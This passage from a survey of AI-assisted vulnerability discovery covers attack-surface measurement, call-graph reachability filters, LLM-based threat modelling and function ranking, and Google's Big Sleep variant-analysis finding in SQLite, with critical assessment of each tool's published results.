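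Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, proposed a definition that doesn't depend on an expert's list. An attack surface, in their definition, consists of three sets:

- entry and exit points, which are the functions that receive data from outside the program or send data out of it
- channels, such as network sockets, through which an attacker can connect
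- untrusted data items, such as files, cookies and database records, which persist between runs and which both the program and the attacker can use

A direct entry point takes data straight from a user, a stored item or another system, while an indirect one gets that data from another entry point inside the program. For example, when a web server's login function passes a password to an authentication module, the module's function that receives the password is an indirect entry point.

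Each item's weight is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights a caller must have. Suppose that full system privileges score 5, access open to anyone scores 1 and administrator-only access scores 5 (these scores are invented). A fully privileged function then has a weight of 5 if anyone can call it and 1 if only administrators can. The final measure is the total weight of each of the three sets.

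The weights are important because the definition of an entry point is broad. A function that reads a settings file is an entry point even if only an administrator can edit the file. Manadhata and colleagues designed the totals for comparing similar programs, such as two mail servers, but the individual weights are probably more useful to an auditor because they rank the entry points within one program. Neither the totals nor the weights predict where the bugs are. A program can have a large attack surface and few vulnerabilities, or the reverse.

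Manadhata and colleagues measured the attack surfaces of two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. They found the direct entry points by searching for functions that call certain C library routines, such as `read`. They could not find a tool to trace data from those functions to the indirect entry points, so their totals are too low. An auditor also needs the indirect entry points, because the code that parses or decodes an attacker's data is often several calls away from the code that receives it.

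### Exposed, reachable and exploitable code

Code is exposed if it takes outside data directly, reachable if some attacker-controlled input can make it run, and exploitable if it has a flaw an attacker can use to do harm. On a website that accepts photos, the function that receives the upload is exposed, and the image decoder it eventually calls is reachable. The decoder is exploitable only if it mishandles some image that gets past the earlier checks.

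Some code that an attacker can reach is not an entry point for the attacker's input. A function that counts visits runs whenever an attacker sends a request, but it may never read anything the attacker wrote. Stored data causes the opposite problem. If a website saves a photo's caption and a nightly job reads it back, the job receives the attacker's text even though no function in the upload code calls the job. An analysis that only follows calls will miss the job unless someone has listed it as a starting point.

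### Filtering with a call graph

Most systems approximate reachability with a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. They list the entry points, parse the code, and record every call. Starting from the entry points, they follow the calls from function to function and discard any function they never reach.

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source system built this way. OpenAnt recognises entry points by patterns, such as the markers that web frameworks use to connect a function to a web address. After filtering, it packages each remaining function with the functions it calls, by default down to three levels, the same depth Heelan chose for ksmbd. These steps use no language model. An agent then searches for each remaining function's callers and traces paths to decide whether outside input can reach unsafe code there. Korda and Evron call the functions that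 pass this check "exploitable", but "exposed" is more accurate because the main search for vulnerabilities comes later.

They ran OpenAnt on eight projects. These are the results for four of them and for all eight together:

| Project | Functions | Left after call-graph filter | Judged exposed | Suspected flaws after attacker simulation | Reproduced by running an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
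| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 15,232 | 390 | 49 | 3 | 1 |
| Rails (web framework) | 13,818 | 89 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| WordPress (publishing system) | 12,177 | 393 | 93 | 20 | 13 |
| n8n (workflow automation) | 16,009 | 794 | 196 | 62 | 49 |
| All eight projects | 64,132 | 2,281 | 586 | 190 | 144 |

The call-graph filter removed 96.4% of the functions. The whole evaluation cost $1,461, and Korda and Evron estimate that having the agent examine every function would have cost about $23,700. They don't report how many vulnerable functions the filter removed, so the saving may have come partly from skipping vulnerable code.

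The analysis may have discarded some functions that outside input can reach. It found only 89 reachable functions among the 13,818 in Rails, which seems implausibly low for a framework that handles web requests. Rails chooses many of its calls at runtime, and OpenSSL relies heavily on tables of function pointers. Both practices hide calls from a tool that reads only source code, so the low counts probably reflect missing links in the call graph as well as harmless code.

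Korda and Evron avoided standard vulnerability datasets because models may have memorised them, and because OpenAnt doesn't look for many of the kinds of bugs they contain, such as missing resource limits. Memorisation isn't a concern for the call-graph filter, which uses no model. Someone could run it on old releases and count how many of the functions repaired by later security fixes remain after filtering.

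Two of OpenAnt's other choices could make it miss bugs. The agent puts defensive code, such as validation and login checks, in a separate class and doesn't pass it to the next stage, although a broken login check is a vulnerability. The simulated attacker has only a web browser and no administrator account. That is reasonable for WordPress but odd for OpenSSL, which often handles data from other programs, and it may partly explain why only 3 of OpenSSL's 28 suspected flaws survived.

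### Reachability from a harness

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers supplied fuzzing harnesses, so the competing systems did not have to find entry points. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes FuzzingBrain, which came fourth in the final. Its analysis service can return a function's source code and details, list every function reachable from a given harness, and list the call paths from a harness to a chosen function. When FuzzingBrain searches a whole codebase, keeping only the reachable functions typically cuts thousands of functions to a more manageable number before a model ranks them.

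Because the number of paths through a large program can be enormous, the path query returns at most 20, and by default ignores any longer than 50 calls in C and C++ or 10 in Java. The team chose these length limits after practice rounds showed that C vulnerabilities often took more calls to reach than Java ones. If there are several thousand paths, the 20 that the model receives may not include the one that leads to the bug.

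Skipping reachability analysis can be expensive. The FuzzingBrain team used up its OpenAI credits in one round because it had assigned workers to unreachable code, according to its blog post *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025). But Sheng and colleagues had so many problems with the speed and correctness of the analysis that they built two frameworks of their own, one for C and C++ and one for Java.

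### Where call graphs go wrong

Call graphs work best when the source code names the function it calls. But a C program can store a function's address in a variable, called a function pointer, and later call whichever function the variable points to. The tool building the graph must then approximate. It can ignore the call, which may make reachable code look unreachable, or link the call to every function that might fit. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes a system that adds these links. If 300 functions take the right kinds of arguments, the graph gains 300 links for a call that may only ever reach two of them.

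Callbacks cause similar trouble. A program hands one of its functions to a library, and the library calls it when something happens, such as a message arriving. The program's own code may never call that function. Plug-ins are harder still, since a program may load them by name while it runs, and their code may be in another repository.

Configuration also affects which code an attacker can reach. Build options determine which code goes into the program, so a graph made from one build leaves out code that other users run. Settings can turn a network service on or off, and the source code can show only the default.

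If a filter keeps unreachable code, the agent wastes some money reading it, but if the filter drops reachable code, no later stage can find the bugs there. It is therefore usually better to include doubtful calls in the graph, unless the graph grows so large that it no longer narrows the search. Researchers have also tried using language models to work out where calls through pointers go, in *Semantic-Enhanced Indirect Call Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024) and *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (2026).

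### What a language model adds

A model can use clues that a call graph leaves out. A function called `handle_client_packet` probably receives network data, even if the graph doesn't show it, and the model may learn from a manual that strangers can write plug-ins. These clues can also mislead. Bommarito's model wrongly rated functions as remotely reachable because they looked like parsers.

These clues can give older tools better starting points. *Boosting Pointer Analysis With LLM-Enhanced Allocation Function Detection* (2025) lists several systems that do this. IRIS and LATTE use a model to label the functions in outside libraries where untrusted data enters or could do damage, so people no longer have to write those labels for each library. Lara uses a model to find the functions in device firmware that take outside input.

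A model can also consult the graph as it works. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) presents codebadger, a tool that lets an agent look up a function's callers or retrieve only the lines that affect a suspicious operation. An agent with this tool found and confirmed an unreported buffer overflow in libtiff, an image library. If the graph is missing a link, the agent can read the surrounding code and continue searching, whereas a fixed filter would stop there.

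The larger benefit is probably in understanding trust. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. A call graph shows that a tool runs whatever script it receives, but not whether this is a flaw. That depends on who supplies the script, as with Stöckli's command-running function.

Before looking for bugs, GitHub's Security Lab has a model list components and entry points, as Stöckli described, and record what each component's users can normally do. The model then suggests likely kinds of vulnerability for each component, and in a separate step checks the suggestions against the code. In one case, it found inconsistent permission checks on copying a document, but dismissed the problem because anyone who could read the document could already copy and paste it.

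On 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users, the model suggested 1,003 issues and classified 139 as real. After merging duplicates, GitHub's researchers inspected 91 by hand. They could not reproduce 20 and rejected 52 as too minor, which left 19 serious vulnerabilities. The project found that a version of the chat program Rocket.Chat accepted any password, because the code never waited for the result of its password check. OpenAnt's classification might set aside a password check like this one as defensive code.

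The researchers conclude that models are good at this kind of threat modelling, meaning working out who might attack a system, how, and what they could gain. They found that desktop applications were hardest, because it is often unclear whether to trust other programs on the same computer. But some of the minor findings required a malicious administrator during installation. An administrator usually controls the system already, so these findings suggest that the model also misjudged some clearer boundaries.

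OpenAI's Codex Security also drafts a threat model from the code, covering entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive data and the areas to review first. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises users to start by editing this draft if the findings seem wrong. This is sensible in a product, but telling the tool to concentrate on upload parsing, for example, gives it a hint about where to look.

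### How accurate are the models' maps?

Published tests provide little evidence of how often models correctly identify entry points and trust boundaries. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close to measuring this. In it, two authors graded models' security reports on case studies, including how well they identified valuable assets, broke applications into parts and described threats. GPT-5-mini met every criterion, while open models mostly fell short. But the grades reward thorough, well-organised reports, which can still omit an entry point.

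*ThreatForest* (2026) generates attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker might take, directly from a repository. The system produced 240 attack steps, and a panel gave its proposed defences an average score of 0.68. No other tool produces the same output, so the score has no baseline.

Researchers usually judge a threat model by comparing it with an expert's, according to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026). That rewards agreement with the expert, even on what to leave out. The paper's alternative is to check threat models against applications with known vulnerabilities, which nobody had explored systematically at the level of a system's design. None of these tests gives the figure that would be most useful for choosing where to audit: the share of known vulnerabilities whose entry point appears on the model's list, along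 with the length of the list.

### A flaw that reachability cannot reveal

Finding the code was only a small part of finding CVE-2020-10701, a missing permission check in libvirt. The function, which Armillotta and colleagues reproduce, sets how long libvirt waits for a reply from a helper program inside a virtual machine. It checks that it has a valid machine, gets the caller's connection, and calls the driver for that type of machine through a function pointer, or reports an error if the driver doesn't support the operation.

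Libvirt also allows read-only connections, whose clients may view virtual machines but not change them. Setting a timeout counts as a change, but without the one-line check, a read-only client could set the timeout to zero and disrupt the service.

A reachability filter would help little here. The function is part of libvirt's public interface, so a good filter would keep it along with all the correct functions around it. There is also no dangerous value to trace, since an administrator might legitimately choose the same timeout. To recognise the flaw, an auditor has to know that libvirt has read-only callers, that this operation counts as a change, and that similar functions block such callers from making changes.

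Antaeus, a system built by Armillotta and colleagues, has an agent read the repository and write a summary before judging any function. The summary covers what the software is for, who uses it and how it identifies them, which resources need protection, what information it gives out, and which interfaces cross a trust boundary. The agent supports each item with file paths and short excerpts. It lists the resources that need protection but leaves the question of who may use them to the later analysis of each function.

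Antaeus also gives the model some local context, including the functions the code calls directly and the definitions of any constants it uses. It follows calls only one level deep to keep the prompt short, whereas OpenAnt follows them three levels deep by default.

Armillotta and colleagues then removed each source of context in turn and tested the system on 35 known logic flaws:

| Model | Full system | Without local context | Without repository summary |
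|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14 | 9 | 8 |

Antaeus found the libvirt flaw only when it had the summary. With Opus 4.7, it found 11 flaws without the summary, and the same 11 plus nine more with it.

The effect may be somewhat smaller. The figure of 20 counts every flaw that Antaeus found in at least one of three runs, while an average run found about 17. The results without the summary appear as a single yes or no for each flaw. If they came from only one run, the fair comparison is 17 to 11, which is still a large drop.

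This experiment measures how well a model judges functions that Antaeus has already selected. Antaeus selects functions by their names and the calls they make, without using the summary. A map of users, resources and boundaries ought to help with selection too, but the experiment doesn't test that.

*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) describes a Python flaw that is even easier to miss, because someone reading only the vulnerable function would see a permission check and move on. The function publishes draft records and checks whether the user may publish, but unlike related functions, it doesn't pass the particular draft to the check. The default rule for publishing allows any user.

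In Sun and Meng's system, one model proposes possible flaws in a given function, and a cheaper model searches the repository for evidence. They tested it on 100 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. The system raised the share of pairs in which both versions were judged correctly from 19–26% to 30–42%, depending on the model. With or without the search, the models gave a wrong explanation of the flaw for 26–55% of the vulnerable functions they correctly flagged.

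## Ranking files and functions by how likely they are to be vulnerable

Even a good reachability filter can leave too much code to read closely. OpenAnt's call-graph filter left 794 functions in n8n, in no particular order. An auditor who can't read them all needs a ranking that puts the files or functions most likely to be vulnerable first.

### Measuring a ranking

The auditor reads down the list and stops at a cut-off. Enrichment is a useful measure alongside precision and ranking recall. It is the proportion of functions above the cut-off that are vulnerable, divided by the proportion in the whole program.

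Suppose a program has N functions, V of them vulnerable. The auditor keeps a share k of all the functions, and this includes a share r of the vulnerable ones, which is the ranking recall. Precision is then rV/kN, while picking at random would give V/N, so:

enrichment = (rV / kN) ÷ (V / N) = r / k

Suppose a program has 50,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a ranker keeps 8 of the 10 plus 5% of the rest. About 2,508 functions remain, and precision is 0.3%. The ranker would be hopeless as a detector, with about 2,500 false alarms for 8 real vulnerabilities, but it cuts the code an auditor has to read to about a twentieth. Enrichment is about 16, because 2,508 functions chosen at random would include only half a vulnerable function on average.

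A poor detector can therefore be a useful filter. A later stage can discard false alarms but can't recover the two lost vulnerabilities, so it makes sense to judge a filter mainly by its recall at a cut-off that leaves no more code than the auditor has time to review.

The maximum enrichment depends on the cut-off. It is 20 for an auditor who keeps 5% of the code and about 4.5 for one who keeps 22%, so enrichment figures from different cut-offs aren't directly comparable.

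### Scores, pairs and small batches

The simplest way to rank with a language model is to have it score each item separately, then sort the items by score. In *Sift or Get Off the PoC*, Gross (2025) reports trying this on the functions changed in a patch. The model's scores were inconsistent even with a clear rubric, and a single number lost much of the detail about each function. Scores also tend to bunch at the top. In the October 2025 talk, Gross noted that more than 200 vulnerabilities published that year had the maximum severity score of 10, so an analyst can't use the score to choose among them.

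Bunching isn't inevitable, though. The cheap model that Bommarito used on Windows also labelled functions without comparing them, and it called only 0.18% of 5.55 million functions critical. It had help from computed facts about each function, such as its distance from an entry point. Bommarito's final score multiplies the model's ratings for reachability, risk and confidence, then adjusts the result using evidence the model can't invent, such as whether the function calls a memory-copying routine. (RoboDuck, an entry in the AI Cyber Challenge, also scores its candidates.)

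Another approach is to show the model two items and ask which is more promising. This is an easier judgement, but comparing every pair among 2,197 functions would take about 2.4 million comparisons. A standard sorting algorithm needs only about 24,000, but one wrong answer early on can leave a promising item too low in the ranking to be considered.

A third approach is to have the model put a whole list in order. When the list is long, models leave items out, repeat them or give a different order each time. The input order also affects the result. Gross addressed these problems by having the model order many short lists.

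### How SiftRank works

SiftRank is Gross's ranking program. The security company Bishop Fox released an earlier version under the name Raink. It takes a set of items and a question, such as which function is most relevant to a security notice, and works as follows:

1. Shuffle the items and split them into batches of about ten.
2. Have the model put each batch in order, and record each item's position, with 1 the most relevant.
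3. Shuffle again and repeat. An item's score is the average of its positions so far, so a low score is good.
4. After each round of batches, sort the items by score and find where the curve bends most sharply. This bend should separate a few relevant items from the many irrelevant ones.
5. When the bend has stayed in the same place for five rounds, or after 50 rounds at most, set aside everything on the wrong side of it.
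6. Start again with the survivors, and continue until one is left or their order stops changing. Then put the items that were set aside back underneath, with the last to go nearest the top.

Shuffling reduces the effect of an unlucky grouping. A good item grouped with even better ones ranks low in that round, but it will probably rank higher in the next.

Gross illustrates this with 536 internet domain endings, ranked by how closely they relate to theoretical mathematics. In the first round, the model puts .academy first in a batch that also contains .dance and .travel. The bend settles at an average position of about 3.6, and about 44 endings remain. After six passes through the whole procedure, the top three are .phd, .science and .degree. The job took 12 seconds and cost four cents.

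Each round needs one model call per batch, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to the number of items, as long as each bend eliminates a good share of them. If it eliminated only a few each time, the later rounds would add many more calls.

### Tests on security patches

The main published test of SiftRank uses the SonicWall patch mentioned earlier. The paper counts 2,197 changed functions, while the talk gave about 1,500. SonicWall's notice described a login bypass involving Base64-encoded session cookies (Base64 writes data as plain text) but didn't identify the faulty code.

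Gross decompiled the functions and had a model summarise each in a few sentences. Gross then paired functions with the ones they call, which gave 2,713 items, and used SiftRank to order them by relevance to the notice. The first cut kept 254 items. Gross grouped these into clusters of functions that call one another, and scored each cluster so that having several high-ranking members raised its score and having weak members lowered it. The top cluster out of 119 had five functions, including the flawed session check. The ranking took 99 seconds and cost $0.82, or about three minutes and $1.47 with the summaries and clustering.

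Narrowing 2,197 functions to five gives an enrichment of more than 400. But this was a single patch, and Gross designed the method to analyse such patches. The question also included a description of the flaw, which someone looking for unknown vulnerabilities would not have. They would have to ask something vaguer, such as which function is most likely to contain a login bypass. Gross has found zero-days in commercial products with questions like that, but gives no success rate.

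Bishop Fox's *Vulnerability Discovery with LLM-Powered Patch Diffing* provides a broader test, using Raink's method on four patches with three Claude models. Each model made nine or ten attempts at each patch. The table shows how often a known vulnerable function came in the top 25, with the rate that a random order would achieve added for comparison:

| Flaw | Changed functions | Haiku 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Random order |
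|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information leak | 27 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | over 99% |
| Format string | 134 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19% |
| Authorization bypass | 1,424 | 8 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4% |
| Stack overflow | 708 | 7 of 9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4% |

Bishop Fox reports success in 66% of cases, but the first row inflates this figure because a top 25 drawn from only 27 functions will almost always include a vulnerable one. The models still did well on this patch, putting a vulnerable function in the top five every time, compared with about a third of the time for a random order. Without the first row, the models succeeded in 45 of 88 attempts, which is still far better than chance.

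The results are nearly all-or-nothing. Sonnet 3.7 found the authorization bypass in every attempt, while Sonnet 4, the newer model, always missed it. Averaging over shuffled batches reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when a model consistently misjudges which code matters, so running a second model would probably help more than rerunning the first.

The stack overflow was hard to find because the notice gave little detail and most of the 708 changes only added a standard protection against such overflows. The models missed it in every attempt until the testers told them to ignore those changes, and then only Haiku found it.

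### Rankings that nobody has checked

Gross's other rankings have no known answer to check against. When SiftRank's predecessor ranked about 3,000 parts of the Linux kernel, the top included KVM (which runs virtual machines), the NFS file server, ksmbd and the Wi-Fi drivers. Chromium and the self-driving system openpilot ranked high among the GitHub projects. The method can therefore handle thousands of very different items and return a sensible list, but Gross adjusted the prompt until the lists looked right, so their looking right doesn't show that they are accurate.

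Counting the vulnerabilities that people later find in high-ranked and low-ranked subsystems would be better evidence. However, researchers look harder at subsystems with a bad reputation, so the count would favour a ranking that only repeated reputations.

Anthropic's rating of files from 1 to 5 has had far more practical use. Carlini and colleagues describe how Claude rates each file before any audit begins. Code that handles logins or parses raw data from the internet can get a 5. Mythos Preview agents then work down from the highest-rated files, each starting from one file. Another agent then reads each bug report and decides whether the bug is real and matters.

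The file rating uses the score-each-item approach with only five possible scores, so it can't rank two hundred files that are all rated 5. This matters much more to a team that can audit only twenty of them than to one that can audit them all.

No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for these ratings. The published figures measure later steps. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates from 281 projects and confirmed 1,726 (91%). That rate might not hold for the other candidates, since Carlini and colleagues send the most severe ones for review first. More importantly, it measures the precision of finished reports, so it would not change if Claude rated a vulnerable file 1 and no agent ever opened it.

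Anthropic could test the ratings fairly easily by running agents on a random sample of files rated 1 or 2 and comparing the number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run with the number from files rated 5. If the low-rated files yielded almost nothing, that would be good evidence that skipping them is safe. Anthropic's later guide, *Using LLMs to secure source code*, has users build a threat model before they look for vulnerabilities. This might improve the ratings because Claude would know who the attackers are.

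### Older ways to predict vulnerable code

Researchers were predicting where vulnerabilities would turn up long before language models could read code. They mostly relied on the code's complexity (such as the number of separate paths through a function), its churn (how much and how often people have changed it), and its number of past bugs. A program can measure all three for every file with very little computation. But they are imprecise predictors, since a function can be complex and frequently changed without ever handling an attacker's data.

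Later researchers trained classifiers on functions that people had labelled vulnerable or safe. These classifiers usually judge one function at a time. According to the security company ZeroPath, datasets such as PrimeVul, which Yangruibo Ding and others released in 2024, made the task harder by pairing vulnerable C functions with their repaired versions.

Kawakoya and colleagues compared their own ranking rules with some of the older methods on 104 known vulnerabilities from 19 C and C++ projects. Each method could keep about 22% of the functions:

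| Method | Repaired functions kept | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Kawakoya and colleagues' rules | 63% | 2.9 |
| Complexity | 31% | 1.4 |
| Number of static-analysis warnings (three tools, separately) | 21–22% | about 1 |
| Random choice | about 21% | about 1 |

Ranking code by complexity helps a little, but ranking it by the number of static-analysis warnings was surprisingly no better than picking at random. All the figures are approximate because the comparison counts every function that a fix changed as vulnerable, and some of those may never have been.

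The winning ranker parses the code and ranks functions without a language model. It scores each function by the roles and kinds of data described earlier, and adds points for loops that step through a buffer without checking for its end in the loop condition, and for code that copies values from a file or packet header into fields later used as lengths, counts or positions. Scoring by these two patterns alone kept 61% of the repaired functions, while scoring by the file's role or the type of data alone kept 28–35%.

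So knowing that a file is a parser may not help much in choosing a function within it. This suggests that even after choosing a good file, an agent still has much to decide about which functions to audit. It doesn't test Anthropic's ratings, which apply to whole files and may take more into account.

Kawakoya and colleagues also gave their rules and a list of patterns to suspect to an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Without this guidance, the agent reported something in the right file for 57 of 108 vulnerabilities and in the right function for 22. With it, the numbers rose to 63 and 35. The agent ran only once per condition on each version of the code. A report in the right function could still describe the wrong bug, and very few reports matched the actual cause, with or without guidance. The guidance also stopped helping in projects with more than 5,000 source files.

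One possible reason is that agents don't always follow a ranking. Armillotta and colleagues found that agents with a ranked list still examined only some of the functions and stopped before reaching the flawed ones.

### How precise are models on realistic code?

Published accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compares three general-purpose language models with three static-analysis tools on ten C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. The models had average F1 scores from 0.75 to 0.80, and the tools from 0.26 to 0.55. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. But the projects were curated, and the flaws included passwords written into the code and outdated libraries, which are easy to recognise.

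*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much harder test, with 500 tasks from 290 real repositories. The agent receives a description of a general type of weakness but nothing about the particular bug. It can run up to 15 read-only commands to search and inspect the repository, and must then name the vulnerable files. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, had a precision of 0.31, a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.23. The older GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.05.

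Although low, these scores are far better than choosing files at random would achieve. In a repository with 1,000 files, two of them vulnerable, random picks would have a precision of 0.2%, so a precision of 31% would be an enrichment of about 155. GPT-5.5's weakness as a ranker is low recall. It names a few files, often correctly, but misses most of the vulnerable ones. An auditor would usually prefer a longer list that missed fewer, but the test doesn't show whether the model could have produced one.

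Several features of the test affect how well the result applies to real audits. Agents were told the type of weakness, a hint they wouldn't have if working unaided. Every repository also contained a matching vulnerability, so the precision figure doesn't count false alarms in sound code. On the other hand, agents had only 15 commands, which is very few for a large repository, and a real audit could allow thousands. Scores fell sharply as repositories grew. The best model on repositories under 100 kilobytes had an F1 of 0.84, though there were only 20 such tasks. Scores also collapsed when five or more files were involved, but the severity of the flaw made little difference.

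Training for the task greatly improved performance. Vijay and colleagues, mostly at Cisco, trained a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to search repositories this way. It scored 0.22, almost matching GPT-5.5, and cost less than $0.002 per task. If that result holds elsewhere, a cheap model trained this way could make the first pass over a codebase, and a stronger model could then read the selected code closely.

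Models do less well when they have to judge single functions. Sun and Meng tested models on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions. Shown only the function, GPT-5.2 flagged 42% of the vulnerable versions and 25% of the repaired ones. If it also flagged 25% of ordinary functions, its enrichment would be only about 1.7, and DeepSeek-V3.2's, calculated the same way, would be 1.2. Letting the models search the repository raises both figures to between 1.8 and 1.9. But ordinary functions should be easier to dismiss than repaired ones, so enrichment in a real audit would probably be higher.

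Semgrep concludes from its tests on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws that filtering the code first and showing a model the parts most likely to be vulnerable consistently works better than giving it whole files. The idea is reasonable, but Semgrep's testers already knew which function was vulnerable and gave it to the model, whereas a real filter would sometimes select the wrong functions.

### Names, familiar code and remembered bugs

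A ranker can do well on a test for reasons that won't help with other code. It may rank a function highly because of a risky-sounding name such as `parse_packet`, or because its training data included public reports of the bug.

SonicWall had removed the function names from the software in Gross's test, so the model can't have relied on them. It probably used other clues in the decompiled code, as its summaries mention authentication and session cookies. Bommarito's model saw function names but was told not to rely on them alone. It rated the Windows function `VirtualProtect`, which changes what a program may do with a block of memory, as low risk because the function only passes requests on to the system. But it also assigned specific flaws, such as a use-after-free, to functions with no memory-writing call to support the claim. A direct test of the influence of names would be to rank the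 same code with its real names and again with meaningless ones, then measure how much the order changed.

Comparing a vulnerable function with its repaired version provides a different check, because the function's name and purpose stay the same when the flaw is removed. When Sun and Meng showed models only the function, the models gave the same verdict on both versions in 59 to 75 of the 100 pairs. In many of these cases, the models were evidently responding to something other than the flaw, or lacked the deciding fact because it was elsewhere in the repository. Sun and Meng cite Huang and colleagues, who found that models trained on vulnerable code learn more about what the code does than about what makes it vulnerable.

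This is a serious fault in a detector but may not be in a ranker, since code that recently had a vulnerability is often worth reading again, and a filter that keeps both versions still keeps the vulnerable one. But a ranker that relies on what vulnerable code usually looks like will keep sending auditors to parsers and login code, and will pass over a flaw in a function that looks dull, like the timeout setting in libvirt.

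It is harder to rule out that models remember bugs from their training data, because 78% of the tasks that Vijay and colleagues used have an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The low scores suggest that any such memory didn't help much. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies, only three of which are about predicting where vulnerabilities will be. They warn that randomly splitting bugs from the same period into training and test sets can't show how well a model will do on future bugs. A fair test would use only bugs that became public after the model's training data ends.

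Kawakoya and colleagues' ranker has no such memory because it only parses code and applies fixed rules. Its 63% recall from 22% of the functions is therefore a useful minimum for a language model to beat on new bugs, especially since the model costs more to run.

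## Starting from a known bug: variant analysis and the SQLite finding

To rank a program's functions, an auditor has to judge all of them, including thousands with no bugs. When somebody has already found a bug, the auditor can save work by searching for similar ones. Security researchers call this variant analysis.

Variant analysis works because programmers repeat mistakes. The Linux kernel has a macro (a shorthand that expands into longer code) for setting up a queue of tasks. The macro can fail when memory runs short, so code that uses it should check for failure. In February 2016 a developer added the missing check to one driver, but the macro appeared in more than 197 other places. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, found 16 separate fixes for this omission, including one from 2023.

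Attackers look for variants too. More than 40% of the zero-days that Google saw in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *Google uses large language model to discover real-world vulnerability*. Published fixes make variants easier to find because they show the original mistake. They also give an AI much less to read. Google gives this as the reason attackers find AI more useful against flaws that already have a fix than for finding zero-days, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

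Big Sleep is an agent that Google Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind. In 2024 its developers thought variant analysis suited language models better than an open-ended search. Google Project Zero explained that a past bug removes much of the ambiguity, because the agent can start from the concrete theory that a similar bug probably exists somewhere else.

### The 2024 SQLite experiment

The team tried this on SQLite after Team Atlanta found a bug there. For each non-trivial recent commit, they gave the agent the developer's message and the changed lines, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might still need fixing, rather than for bugs the commit had introduced.

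The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a fairly large commit that changed how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, whose rows come from code instead of storage. The agent worked out that SQLite had probably been mixing up the numbering of some query conditions. It guessed that any remaining flaw would be in two planning functions that handle those conditions, and began reading them.

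After several more steps, the agent ran a modified version of the test that came with the commit. The test failed to run because it needed an extension that this build of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched for virtual tables that the build did have and, from the several it found, picked `generate_series`, which produces sequences of numbers. It wrote a query to make SQLite run one of the suspected planning functions. That function then called `seriesBestIndex`, which plans queries on this table, and the program crashed.

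SQLite gives each condition a column number, and uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. `seriesBestIndex` treated −1 as an ordinary column number and wrote to memory just before the start of a small array. The team's build included a debugging check that stopped the program when this happened. Ordinary builds omit the check, so the write damages a pointer that the program is about to use. An attacker could probably exploit this. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in early October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the flaw reached an official release.

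Before the crash, the agent had only a vague idea that SQLite might handle some conditions incorrectly, and it did not explain the fault clearly until afterwards. Project Zero describes the bug as only loosely related to the starting commit.

### What people chose and what the agent chose

People chose SQLite, the set of commits and the kind of problem to look for. They also supplied a build with debugging checks that would make a subtle memory error obvious. The agent chose which functions to read, which virtual table to use and what query to run.

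By the standard used for Heelan's ksmbd experiment, the commits did not reveal the flaw's location, because the team would have supplied the same ones if the flaw had been elsewhere. But the starting commit led the agent to the query planner, and its test showed how to exercise the right code. The agent then moved from the planner to a function in a different part of SQLite.

That last step is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears. The agent needed a virtual table for its test and chose `generate_series` as a starting point, without suspecting the table itself. With a different table, it might have missed the bug. The model's memory of SQLite may also have influenced the choice, since it often used `generate_series` in tests without searching first. The agent had found a promising region, the code that passes conditions to virtual tables, but had not singled out the vulnerable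 function.

Project Zero didn't report how many commits it tried or how many runs found nothing, so its success rate can't be compared with those of other methods. It also didn't report a control, such as the same number of runs on SQLite with no starting commit. A control would be particularly useful because the bug had so little to do with the commit.

Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, was impressed but called the bug relatively simple. He said in IT Brew's *Google's 'Big Sleep' AI agent finds a zero day* (2024) that the biggest caveat was the agent's need for full source code. That objection has since weakened because Bajaj and colleagues' agents have worked with decompiled Windows drivers.

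### Why fuzzing had missed it

SQLite is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, yet it contained a bug that a short query could trigger and nobody had found. OSS-Fuzz's harness didn't include the `generate_series` extension, and a second harness contained an older version of `seriesBestIndex` that didn't have the bug. A suitable configuration for the fuzzer AFL existed, but few people seemed to use it.

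To see whether fuzzing could find the bug, the team checked that the seed inputs contained the relevant keywords, then ran AFL on the program it had given the agent. AFL found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary didn't help. The team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very close to the one that caused the crash, and that coverage was a poor guide in this case.

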